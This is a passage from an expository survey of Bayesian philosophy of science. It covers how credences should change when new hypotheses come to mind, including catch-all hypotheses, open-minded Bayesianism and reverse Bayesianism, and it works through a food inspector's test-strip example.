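The model is simple partly because it assumes so much. Eva and Hartmann criticise one of Earman's conditions for coming too close to what he wanted to prove. Their own condition, they note, is equivalent to A raising the probability of T. They rely on this being obvious, and it probably is in most cases. They also leave historians to find out whether scientists have credences in propositions like A and revise them in this way.

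Sagrafena (2022), in *The Old Evidence Problem and the Inference to the Best Explanation*, connects Eva and Hartmann's proposal with the older idea of inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Sagrafena argues that the proposal relies on one particular version of this practice, and that it is still unclear whether scientists use that version. The proposal also leaves the static problem unsolved. Sagrafena tries to solve that problem by combining inference to the best explanation with Howson's imagined ignorance, but the difficulties with imagined ignorance come back.

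The word "available" makes a theory's support depend on which other theories people have thought of. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke claimed that the sun is slightly flattened, which would have accounted for part of Mercury's shift. Einstein's figure of 43 arcseconds would then have been too large, while a rival theory by Carl Brans and Dicke had a constant that could be adjusted to fit the remainder. Later measurements found far too little flattening to support the rival theory. On Eva and Hartmann's account, a physicist who took Dicke seriously should have lost confidence in general relativity for a while, although nobody had found a mistake in Einstein's calculation. That result is sensible, and the replies that consider T alone can't easily explain it.

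It is less reassuring for the inspector. When she first thought of dirty strips, they were the only available hypothesis that accounted well for five positives, because she had thought of nothing else. A became false as soon as she thought of the vengeful waiter. Someone with little imagination could go on believing A indefinitely. To use the formula, she needs a credence in dirty strips supposing that no other available hypothesis explains the positives. That credence depends on how likely she thinks it is that the true explanation hasn't occurred to her yet.

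## Reserving probability for theories nobody has thought of yet, from 1970

The inspector could have prepared for this before the meal by listing "clean", "careless" and "something else". Her credences could then have added up to 1 without her being certain that the kitchen was either clean or careless. When she thought of dirty strips, she could have given that hypothesis some of the credence she had reserved for "something else".

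In 1970, Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed assigning probability to the hypothesis that none of the theories so far formulated is true, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. In his version of Bayesianism, which he called "tempered personalism", credences are personal opinions, but scientists have to temper them with open-mindedness. The catch-all represents that open-mindedness in the calculation.

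Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. Scientists usually judge a new theory's plausibility by its content, for instance how simple it is and how well it agrees with accepted laws, but the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above". In the usual example, a physicist in the 1890s could prefer one classical theory to another because it fitted the data better, but could not check the fit of a theory that nobody had written down. Shimony therefore confined exact calculation to the theories under investigation, which he described as "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" (quoted in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*).

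This advice is sensible, but the inspector still doesn't know how much probability to reserve, so she can't tell how much credence to give the hypothesis of dirty strips, only that it can have some.

### Shaving new theories off the reserve

In 1992 John Earman described what would happen if the reserve did have a size. Each new theory would be "shaven off" from the catch-all, taking part of its credence and leaving the older theories' credences unchanged.

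Earman had two complaints about this picture. The first was that later theories get smaller and smaller shares, until a new one has "not much of a fighting chance". Suppose the reserve starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left. The first theory gets 0.1, but the tenth gets only about 0.0002, merely because nine others were proposed before it.

His second complaint was that scientific revolutions don't happen this way. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, rival theories by Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham kept the classical picture of space and time. Einstein's theory took credence from those rivals, whereas a theory shaved off the catch-all takes credence only from the reserve.

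The first complaint holds only if nothing refills the reserve. If every theory on the list predicts badly, a Bayesian should become more confident that the truth is not on the list. Suppose the inspector had reserved 0.01 for "something else", split the rest evenly between "clean" and "careless", and thought that "something else" would produce five positives one time in ten. After the fifth strip, her credence in "something else" would have been 0.86, leaving about 0.14 for "careless" and almost nothing for "clean". She could then have given dirty strips a generous share of the 0.86. But she would have needed the one-in-ten figure, and it is hard to see how she could have got it.

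### Open-minded Bayesianism

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, who devised the inspector's case, published the most detailed version of the catch-all in 2016. Their version, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, uses no such figure.

They first reduce every hypothesis to the probabilities it gives to the possible results. Five strips have 32 possible results, and "clean" and "careless" are each a function that assigns a probability to every one of them. A vaguer hypothesis, such as "this kitchen infects between 10% and 30% of its dishes", is a set of such functions. The catch-all is the set of all the functions that no formulated hypothesis covers. It includes the functions for every other rate of infection, and those in which one infected dish makes the next more likely to be infected.

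The function that gives five positives a probability of 1 was therefore in the catch-all from the start, though the inspector had no theory that corresponded to it. One drawback is that theories with the same predictions count as the same hypothesis. The theory that a vengeful waiter infected every dish she ordered corresponds to the same function as the theory that the strips were dirty. To tell them apart, she has to enlarge the set of possible results, for example by dipping a spare strip in boiled water.

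The next step is to assign priors. In what Wenmackers and Romeijn call the "vocal" version, the catch-all gets a prior, but only as a symbol, τ, that stands for some unspecified number between 0 and 1. The other priors shrink to make room for it:

clean: 0.5 × (1 − τ)

careless: 0.5 × (1 − τ)

catch-all: τ

The catch-all's likelihood is another unspecified number, x. After five positives, Bayes' theorem gives

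P(careless given E) = 0.5(1 − τ) × 0.2⁵ / [0.5(1 − τ) × (0.01⁵ + 0.2⁵) + τx]

The inspector can't calculate this without knowing τ and x. But the posterior of "clean" has the same denominator and the same factor of 0.5(1 − τ), so both cancel when she divides one posterior by the other. "Careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "clean", whatever she assumes about theories she hasn't thought of.

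When dirty strips occur to her, she splits the catch-all in two:

τ = P(dirty strips) + τ′

Here τ′ is the prior of a new, smaller catch-all. She assigns both parts after seeing the evidence, so P(dirty strips) is a retroactive prior. She then applies Bayes' theorem to the five positives in the usual way.

The "silent" version leaves out τ and x. The inspector states every credence on the supposition that one of her formulated hypotheses is true, and says nothing about how probable that is. When a new hypothesis arrives, she chooses a credence q for it and scales down the rest:

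new credence in an old hypothesis = (1 − q) × its old posterior

If she gives "dirty strips" a probability of 0.9, "careless" falls from 0.9999997 to about 0.1, and "clean" falls from about 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 100 million. The ratio between "careless" and "clean" stays the same, though philosophers disagree about whether it always should.

The silent version is simpler, but it lets the inspector choose any q she likes, so the five positives need not affect her choice. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend combining the two versions. The inspector should use the silent version while her list of theories is fixed. When she adds a new theory, she should switch to the vocal version, calculate the theory's posterior from a retroactive prior, and then return to the silent version.

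Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, argues that this answers both of Earman's complaints. New hypotheses still stand a chance, because the old priors are scaled down each time one arrives, and a new theory can become more probable than the old ones, as Einstein's did.

Both answers have drawbacks. The reserve can't visibly run out because nobody has said how large it is, and Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that Earman's first worry returns once someone gives τ a value. As for revolutions, splitting the catch-all doesn't change the full credence in "careless", which is the same expression in τ and x before and after the split. Only its share among the formulated hypotheses falls. On this account, Einstein reduced the credence in Lorentz's theory only on the supposition that one of the theories formulated by then was true.

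### The inspector's final credences

Wenmackers and Romeijn finish the case by giving the three hypotheses equal retroactive priors, which makes dirty strips 1/0.2⁵, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen. But the inspector had no particular reason to think the two equally likely before the meal, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. The table keeps "clean" and "careless" equally probable beforehand and assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true.

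| Prior odds of dirty strips to "careless" | Odds after five positives | Final credence in dirty strips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3,125 to 1 | 0.9997 |
| 1 to 1,000 | about 3 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 320 | 0.003 |

In every row, the five positives multiply the odds by 3,125, so anyone who starts with odds above 1 to 3,125 for dirty strips over a careless kitchen should conclude that dirty strips are more likely. The three inspectors in the table disagree about whether to blame the strips only because they chose different retroactive priors, and open-minded Bayesianism has no rule for choosing one.

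Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates where they exist. If the manufacturer's records show that one pack in 2,000 is contaminated, the middle row applies to the inspector. If they show one in two million, the bottom row applies. This is much better than guessing, but she still has to decide which packs to count, because the rate for all packs ever sold may be very different from the rate for packs that have spent a week in a warm van.

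Even the factor of 3,125 depends on the details of the example. Romanovskiy reports that the philosopher Richard Bradley worked through the same example without a catch-all and found dirty strips only 20 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Bradley used different priors, and his inspector thinks of dirty strips after the second dish, so only the last three strips test the idea.

Testing the spare strip in boiled water would settle the question more easily than arguing about priors. The strip will turn positive if the strips are dirty, but not if either of her original hypotheses is true, so even the inspector in the bottom row would change her mind. Scientists often can't run such a test for years, and until they can, their credence in a late hypothesis depends on a prior like the ones in the table.

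### Why nobody can calculate the catch-all's likelihood

The likelihood of the catch-all is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses in it, weighted by how probable each one is. Five positives would be certain under some of those hypotheses and impossible under others. To work out the average, the inspector would need to know what the hypotheses are and how much credence each deserves, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need a catch-all. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of this likelihood, and thought that estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

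The result depends heavily on the guessed likelihood. With 0.01 in reserve and a likelihood of one in ten, the inspector's credence in "something else" rose to 0.86. With a likelihood of one in 10,000, it would have fallen to 0.006. Before she thought of dirty strips, she had no clear way to tell which likelihood was closer to the truth.

The likelihood of the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. In an example Romanovskiy borrows from Sherrilyn Roush, the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is that Mary is not pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false positive rate, which the manufacturer has measured. Physicists have no such figure for the hypothesis that the Standard Model, their current theory of particles, is false.

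Strevens mentions and quickly dismisses an alternative, which is to use the average likelihood of the theories already on the list. For the inspector, this average is 0.00016. The first hypothesis she took out of the catch-all had a likelihood of 1, more than 6,000 times as high. The gap is unsurprising, because people usually look for new hypotheses when the old ones have made the evidence very improbable.

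Salmon concluded that scientists should only compare theories with one another. For any two theories,

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

and the catch-all does not appear. Salmon thought this was enough, because he agreed with the historian Thomas Kuhn that scientists never judge a theory in isolation but always choose between rivals.

Knowing how probable a theory is compared with its known rivals is enough for deciding which theory to work on, but not for deciding how much to rely on it. The inspector's "careless" hypothesis was millions of times as probable as its only rival, but it could still have been very improbable.

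Some physicists need more than comparisons, since they want to know whether to keep believing a theory that experiments have not yet confirmed. One such theory is supersymmetry, the proposal that every known type of particle has an undiscovered partner. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) defines unknown rivals by what they can explain. For each fact that supersymmetry or a related theory would explain, the model adds a hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This avoids most of the trouble over the rivals' likelihood, but someone still has to choose a credence in the existence of each rival. The model also assumes that these credences don't depend on whether supersymmetry is true, which simplifies the calculation but is not obviously right.

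### How often the truth was missing from the list

History may guide how much credence to reserve. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories better than the ones they had. At almost any date, the available evidence also supported some later theory that nobody had conceived. Stanford calls these theories "unconceived alternatives" and concludes that we should not be convinced that our own best theories are true. If he is right, the catch-all deserves a high credence, at least in fundamental science.

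This is a real answer to the complaint that nobody has any basis for giving the catch-all a prior. Romanovskiy accepts it for high-level theories but questions how far it extends. Historians of medicine still don't know whether syphilis was already present in Europe before the fifteenth-century outbreak or came from the Americas. A catch-all for that question would cover explanations nobody has proposed, and we can learn little about how probable those are from the fate of past theories of matter. We can learn even less from it about restaurant kitchens. The inspector would do better to ask her colleagues how often a run of positives turned out to have a cause they had not considered.

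Their answer would give her a prior for "something else", but it would not give her a likelihood or show how much of that prior to assign to dirty strips. Stanford's record has the same limits. It may justify a credence of 0.9 that the true theory of matter is still unknown, but it does not show how much of that 0.9 the next proposal should get.

Philosophers have also tried to show that some theories have few unconceived alternatives. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) discusses the "no alternatives argument". If scientists have looked hard for a rival to a theory and found none, that is some evidence that few rivals exist. The weakness is that the scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find the rivals that do exist.

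The argument's strength depends on how likely the search was to miss an existing rival. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that a theory has no rivals. If many physicists have searched for thirty years, and would have missed an existing rival with a probability of 0.3, their failure to find one raises the 0.5 to 0.77. If the inspector thinks for one minute, and would have missed a rival with a probability of 0.95, it rises only to 0.51. This helps to make precise the worry that a person with little imagination will always think their explanation is the only one available. Their failure to think of another is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

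### Cars that won't start

Most people asked how much probability to reserve for "something else" will have to rely on intuition. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how well people do this. The experiments used fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and main results.

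The tree showed reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree missing three of the six main branches. Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch.

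Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and another 39 under starting, ignition and mischief, the three branches missing from one of the shorter trees. Students who saw that shorter tree should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", six times as many, but they put only twice as many there. They assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see, much as "careless" gained whatever credence the other hypotheses lost in the inspector's arithmetic.

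Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

The students may have had a reason for underestimating the last branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. People are making a mistake if they underestimate the branch because the missing causes don't come easily to mind. But if they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes, they are reasoning sensibly from a misleading diagram. The inspector doesn't have that excuse, because she drew up her own list.

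In the first experiment, the figure for "all other problems" was about a third of what it should have been. An error of that size matters much less than the thousandfold differences between the retroactive priors in the inspector's table. But any driver would have recognised the missing causes, such as a faulty ignition. People may be much worse at allowing for causes they have never heard of.

### Is "something else" different from other hypotheses?

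The philosopher Chloé de Canson thinks her colleagues have exaggerated the difficulty. As she reconstructs their objection in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, we don't understand what the catch-all means, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence, which means we can't give it a credence and therefore shouldn't use it.

De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content. In her main example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient may reasonably think it is probably neither. They might even find this easier to judge than whether a novel is more likely than poems.

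She also doubts that the catch-all is unusually hard to understand. Someone with no training in physics may hear that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "something else". All three are equally obscure to that person, yet nobody objects if they assign credences to the first two.

De Canson argues that new possibilities refine old ones. When the recipient learns that poems can be in prose or in verse, the old possibility "poems" splits into two. Everybody describes that case this way, and she thinks learning about short stories is no different, because "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". In both cases the person comes to distinguish possibilities they had lumped together, without losing any old possibility. Anyone who has a credence in rain also has one in no rain, and by the same logic anyone who has a credence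 in "novel or poems" has one in its negation, which is the catch-all. The catch-all is therefore not a special device for accommodating future ideas.

This seems right about the prior. The inspector may not be able to say whether "something else" should have a probability of 0.01 or 0.02, but she can probably say that it should be less than 0.5, and many ordinary hypotheses are no easier to judge. The argument is less convincing about the likelihood. The recipient can relate "something else" to the evidence because they know the friend's tastes, whereas the inspector had no comparable knowledge of how unknown causes would affect her strips. De Canson also separates how to describe awareness growth from which rules should govern it, and her refinement view covers only the description. It implies that dirty strips were part of "something else" all along, but not how large a part.

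### Whether the list must include "none of the above"

On de Canson's account, an orthodox Bayesian must include the catch-all. Romanovskiy argues that it is allowed but not required. In his example, Liudmila wonders whether her partner will take her to a Surinamese, Indonesian or Italian restaurant, and has forgotten that there is a Mexican one nearby. He thinks that failing to consider "somewhere else" does not by itself make her irrational.

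Strevens's betting argument seems to show that she is, since it implies that she should bet everything she owns, for no gain, that she will go to one of the three restaurants. Romanovskiy answers that she can't consider the bet without considering that she might go somewhere else. Once she does, she should add the catch-all to her list and refuse the bet. The argument therefore shows what she should do after hearing the offer, not that her earlier list was defective.

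He also considers de Canson's earlier argument that nobody should be certain of a claim that only observation could settle if they haven't made the observation. Romanovskiy replies that Liudmila has temporarily assumed, rather than concluded, that she will go to one of the three restaurants. She can drop the assumption when something prompts her to.

His position is easier to accept because the inspector can do the calculation without the catch-all. In 2010 Strevens suggested that when someone proposes a new theory, a Bayesian should draw up a new list of theories, assign new priors, and conditionalize again on all the evidence so far. With equal priors, this method also makes dirty strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and it leaves the choice of prior just as open.

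But the defence covers only people who haven't thought of "something else", and few working scientists or food inspectors go long without thinking of it. Anyone who knows that strips, instruments and theories sometimes fail unexpectedly has already considered the catch-all in general terms. The inspector may still leave it out to keep her arithmetic simple, but then she is assuming that the kitchen is either clean or careless, and she should question that assumption before she closes the restaurant.

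## How other beliefs should change when a new possibility comes to mind: work since 2013

When the inspector gives dirty strips a credence of 0.9, open-minded Bayesianism requires her to scale down her credences in "careless" and "clean" by the same factor. The rules of probability alone would allow her to divide the remaining 0.1 in any way.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, gave the equal scaling a name and derived it from assumptions about rational choice. Their rule is that awareness growth leaves the ratios between the old credences unchanged:

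P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

P stands for the credences before the new possibility comes to mind, and P₊ for those afterwards. A and B are any two incompatible possibilities that already had some credence.

### Conditionalization in reverse

Suppose someone is going to the cinema without knowing what is on. They have considered only a thriller, with a credence of 0.6, and a comedy, with a credence of 0.4. They then realize that the film could be a drama, and give that a credence of 0.25. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two credences each fall by a quarter, to 0.45 and 0.30, so a thriller is still 1.5 times as probable as a comedy.

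If a poster outside the cinema now rules out a drama, conditionalization scales the remaining credences back up. Since 0.45 / 0.75 is 0.6 and 0.30 / 0.75 is 0.4, the filmgoer returns to their original credences. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, explain the name "reverse Bayesianism" by the fact that conditionalizing the new credences on the old list gives back the old credences. This is attractive because an idea that somebody considers and then rejects should usually have no lasting effect on their other credences.

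Karni and Vierø get to the rule through bets. Imagine one bet that pays $20 if the film is a thriller and another that pays $30 if it is a comedy. Each is worth $12 to the filmgoer, who has no reason to prefer either, and neither pays anything if the film is a drama. Karni and Vierø assume that discovering a new possibility should not change anyone's preference between two bets that pay the same if that possibility is true. The filmgoer must therefore still value the bets equally after thinking of dramas, so

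20 × P₊(thriller) = 30 × P₊(comedy)

and a thriller is again one and a half times as probable as a comedy.

The rule doesn't determine how much credence the drama should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine anyone's priors either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the inspector choose a credence. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that people learn the probability of a new possibility when they discover it. That might be true when someone reads about a drug's side effect in a medical journal, but not when someone has a hunch about test strips.

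### Splitting an old possibility or adding a new one

The film example comes from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), which uses a fuller version to distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. The filmgoer knows the film is foreign and at first considers two languages and two genres.

| What the filmgoer considers | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| At first | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy |
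| After realising that the language may be easy or hard to follow | The same four, each in an easy and a hard version |
| After realising instead that the film may be a drama | The same four, plus French drama and German drama |

Thinking of the difficulty of the language is a refinement, because it splits possibilities already on the list, while thinking of dramas is an expansion, because it adds new ones. (On de Canson's view, this too is a refinement, because it splits "something else".) After an expansion, some of the old credences have to fall to make room for the new possibilities. After a refinement they can all stay as they were, and Richard Bradley, who defended reverse Bayesianism in 2017, held that they should. If the credence in a French comedy was 0.2, the credences in an easy one and a hard one would add up to 0.2.

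In both cases, someone who thought a German film twice as likely as a French one should apparently still think so, because thinking of dramas is no reason to consider a French film more likely.

Whether the possibility of dirty strips is an expansion or a refinement depends on how the inspector words her list. If she is listing explanations of the five positives, it is an expansion, because it adds a third explanation. It is a refinement if she is listing conditions of the kitchen, because the kitchen is still either clean or careless, and she has divided each case by whether the strips are good or dirty.

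The wording makes a great difference to the result. If the strips are dirty, the positives reveal nothing about the kitchen, and her credence that it is careless should go back to 0.5. With a credence of 0.9 in dirty strips,

P₊(careless kitchen) = 0.1 × 0.9999997 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

Before she thought of the strips, she considered a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. Now she should consider it only about 1.2 times as probable. Reverse Bayesianism holds between "careless kitchen, good strips" and "clean kitchen, good strips", but not between "careless kitchen" and "clean kitchen". She needs the second comparison to decide whether to close the restaurant.

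### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson give three counterexamples that work in much the same way. In one, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they were planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had not thought of.

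For example, suppose you began with a credence of 0.9 that the two are having an affair, 0.08 that they are warm friends, and 0.02 that they are only acquaintances. Then you think of the party and give it a credence of 0.6. If there is a party, you think it 90% likely that they are warm friends and only 5% likely that they are having an affair. If there isn't, you keep your original credences. Your credence in an affair should then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.39, and your credence in warm friendship about 0.57. An affair was about eleven times as probable as warm friendship and is now less probable, although you have seen nothing new.

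Their scientific example is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists already had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Einstein's theory gave them a reason to change their relative credences in the possible answers.

The third counterexample is a refinement. When it occurs to the filmgoer that the language might be easy or hard, they also remember that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chooses easy films. They associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose they had thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, and now give easy language a credence of 0.8. If thrillers make up 70% of the easy films and 20% of the hard ones, the credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.6. The ratio of the credence in a thriller to the credence in a comedy rises from 1 to 1.5, even though no new possibility was added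 to the list.

A defender of the rule could reply that the filmgoer is only correcting a mistake, since they knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty. That seems right. The inspector also knew all along that strips come from a factory, but it would be harsh to call her earlier reasoning a logical mistake.

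Another defence of the rule splits the change into two steps. The ratios stay fixed when the new idea joins the list, and can change afterwards as the person learns something more. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the person learns nothing more. The second step would be a spontaneous change of mind, and calling it learning would only protect the rule from counterexamples.

The best defence is that the old propositions have changed their meaning. On this view, "the kitchen is careless" used to mean "the kitchen is careless and the strips are good", and the ratio between the probabilities of the propositions in their old sense hasn't changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and think it more natural to say a sentence expresses the same proposition before and after. The defence works better for the inspector than they allow, because she assumed accurate strips when she set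 her likelihoods and can write that assumption into both hypotheses. But she could add "and the strips are good" only after thinking of bad strips, so she can use the defence to clarify her reasoning afterwards, but not to predict which ratios will stay the same.

### Which credences a new idea leaves alone

Steele and Stefánsson trace the trouble to a difference between learning a fact and thinking of a new possibility. They split conditionalization into two requirements. When you learn a fact, you must become certain of it and leave every credence conditional on it unchanged. For example, if you think a match is 90% likely to be off if it rains, you should still think so after learning that it is raining. The first requirement covers the credences that the fact directly affects, and the second covers those it doesn't.

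Steele and Stefánsson then look for a similar division when awareness grows. The obvious candidate is a rule they call Awareness Rigidity, under which every credence should be what it was before, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The surprise party fits this rule, since supposing there was no party leaves you thinking what you thought before. But after a refinement the old possibilities still cover everything, so the supposition adds nothing and the rule forbids any change. The filmgoer's credence in a thriller would have to stay at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the rule holds for every expansion.

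Their explanation is that a new idea changes every possibility on the list. In their model, a possibility is a way of marking each basic proposition true or false. When the filmgoer adds "the language is easy" to the basic propositions, "French thriller" and every other old entry each cover two possibilities instead of one. There is then no clear line between the credences that the new idea affects and those that it doesn't, so there is no general way to say what "changing as little as possible" would mean.

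They still find reverse Bayesianism useful for describing cases where a new idea has no bearing on the comparison between two old possibilities. But to know whether hers is such a case, the inspector must judge whether dirty strips bear on the comparison, and she can't use the rule to make that judgment.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases with the same form to argue that no restriction of this sort will fix the rule.

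Suppose you are staying with your friend Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give credence 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In another case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give credence 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you discover that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

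The table shows credences that would be sensible in each case, with illustrative figures for the new possibilities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is singing | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| How the coin lands | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely to be the singer, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. In the coin example, heads and tails should stay equally likely, which makes heads more likely than a lion. Reverse Bayesianism in its general form would keep all these ratios fixed. "A tenant" and "Bob" both started out as likely as the landlord, so both would have to remain so, which would leave no probability for another tenant.

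Steele and Stefánsson had earlier proposed applying the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the pair in question, meaning that it excludes both members or that supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. Mahtani shows that this gives a good answer for the flat but a bad one for the coin. Stonehenge excludes both heads and a lion, so those two would have to keep equal credences. To make room for Stonehenge, you would have to lower heads to, say, 0.4, and so expect a fair coin to land tails 60% of the time.

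The two cases must differ in something other than your credences in the listed possibilities. Mahtani thinks they differ in your attitude towards the possibilities you had not considered. Suppose you turn on the kitchen tap, and the singer shouts that the landlord should fix the water because "Bob and I are your tenants". You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, but astonished if Bob and the landlord are close friends whose small flat you know well. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference in surprise must come from some attitude you already had. If that attitude was a credence, and a change in the singer's voice brought the idea to mind, ordinary conditionalization can explain how your credences change.

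The coin case may have a simpler explanation. You knew that the coin was fair, and the picture on the back has nothing to do with how it lands. But that knowledge also isn't part of the bare list of credences, so this explanation supports Mahtani's main point. Mahtani leaves some cases aside, including radically new concepts, towards which a person may have had no attitude at all.

The inspector can partly apply this by asking how surprised she would have been if a colleague had phoned on her way to the restaurant and told her that the strips were contaminated. Her retroactive prior should be fairly high if she would have groaned and turned back, and low if she would have refused to believe it. This is difficult to judge because she now has to imagine her reaction while looking at five positive strips.

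*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024), a reply to Mahtani, divides awareness growth into two stages. The person first revises the list of possibilities, then extends their credences to cover it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. The inspector would then at least have to decide whether she is listing explanations or kitchens before she starts calculating.

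Richard Pettigrew surveyed the candidate rules in a 2024 article and concluded that awareness growth constrains our credences less than new evidence does. One reason to think so is that conditionalization can serve as a plan. The inspector can decide before the meal how she would respond to a fifth positive strip, and others can criticise her decision, but she can't plan a response to an idea she hasn't had.

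### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

In the cases so far, every old possibility remained open after the new one came to mind, but a discovery can also rule some out. The Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, led physicists to consider new theories and also contradicted predictions they had relied on. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the theory to such cases by requiring the ratios to stay the same only among possibilities that are open both before and after the discovery.

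In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be fit to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being fit next month, and otherwise he will be fit next year. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, so he will not be able to compete next month and may never compete again.

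His list has gained one possibility and lost another. The only old possibility left is that he will compete next year whether or not he takes the drug. Since there is no other old possibility to compare it with, the rule does not constrain how he divides his credence between that and never competing again. The inspector would be in the same position if the manufacturer wrote to say that every strip in her batch was dirty, because that would introduce a new explanation and eliminate both of the old ones that relied on good strips.

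One could also treat the change as two steps, in which the athlete first adds the new possibility and then conditionalizes on what he has learned. Karni and colleagues point out that his final credences can be the same either way, but that his decisions in between may differ. If he has realised that the drug might end his career but not yet that it rules out competing next month, he may still take it.

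Karni and colleagues argue that a discovery can refute a possibility outright but can only support one, never prove it, so they think it reasonable to remove the refuted possibilities and keep the ratios among the rest. But a discovery can favour one possibility over another without refuting either, as in the surprise party example, so this argument does not answer Steele and Stefánsson's objection.

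### What people do when a new possibility appears

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched someone draw 20 balls, putting each one back, from an urn that held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth five cents each. Participants then estimated the probability of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers.

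Next, the experimenters drew one ball from a second urn, revealing a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens. They then emptied the second urn's 15 balls into the first, and participants gave new estimates. The true ratio of 80-token balls to 190-token balls stayed at 0.67, while the true probabilities of drawing them fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%.

On average, participants came very close to the rule. The average change in the ratio was between −0.04 and 0.02 in each of the four groups. Their average estimates for the old prizes fell by 8 to 14 percentage points, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Only about a fifth kept the ratio exactly the same, and most of the others raised or lowered it slightly. In one group significantly more people raised it than lowered it, but the average change was less than 0.01.

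Participants also assigned almost no probability to prizes they had not seen. Experimenters had told half the groups that the urn held only two prizes, so these participants were right to assign none. They had warned the other groups that new prizes might be added at any time, yet 182 of the 193 people in those groups gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 100%. Some may have done so from habit, since nobody asked about unseen prizes.

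Becker and colleagues did ask about unseen colours in the second experiment, with 174 participants at Warwick. Each participant drew 30 marbles from each of several virtual urns holding two to four colours. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they hadn't. About a third still expected unseen colours after the last draw. People can evidently reserve credence for unknown possibilities when asked about them, but many don't do so unprompted.

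Ratios again stayed about the same when a new colour appeared. None of nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because a button let participants re-enter their previous estimates. In one urn, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio between the first two colours exactly, but 46 of those 75 had not changed either estimate.

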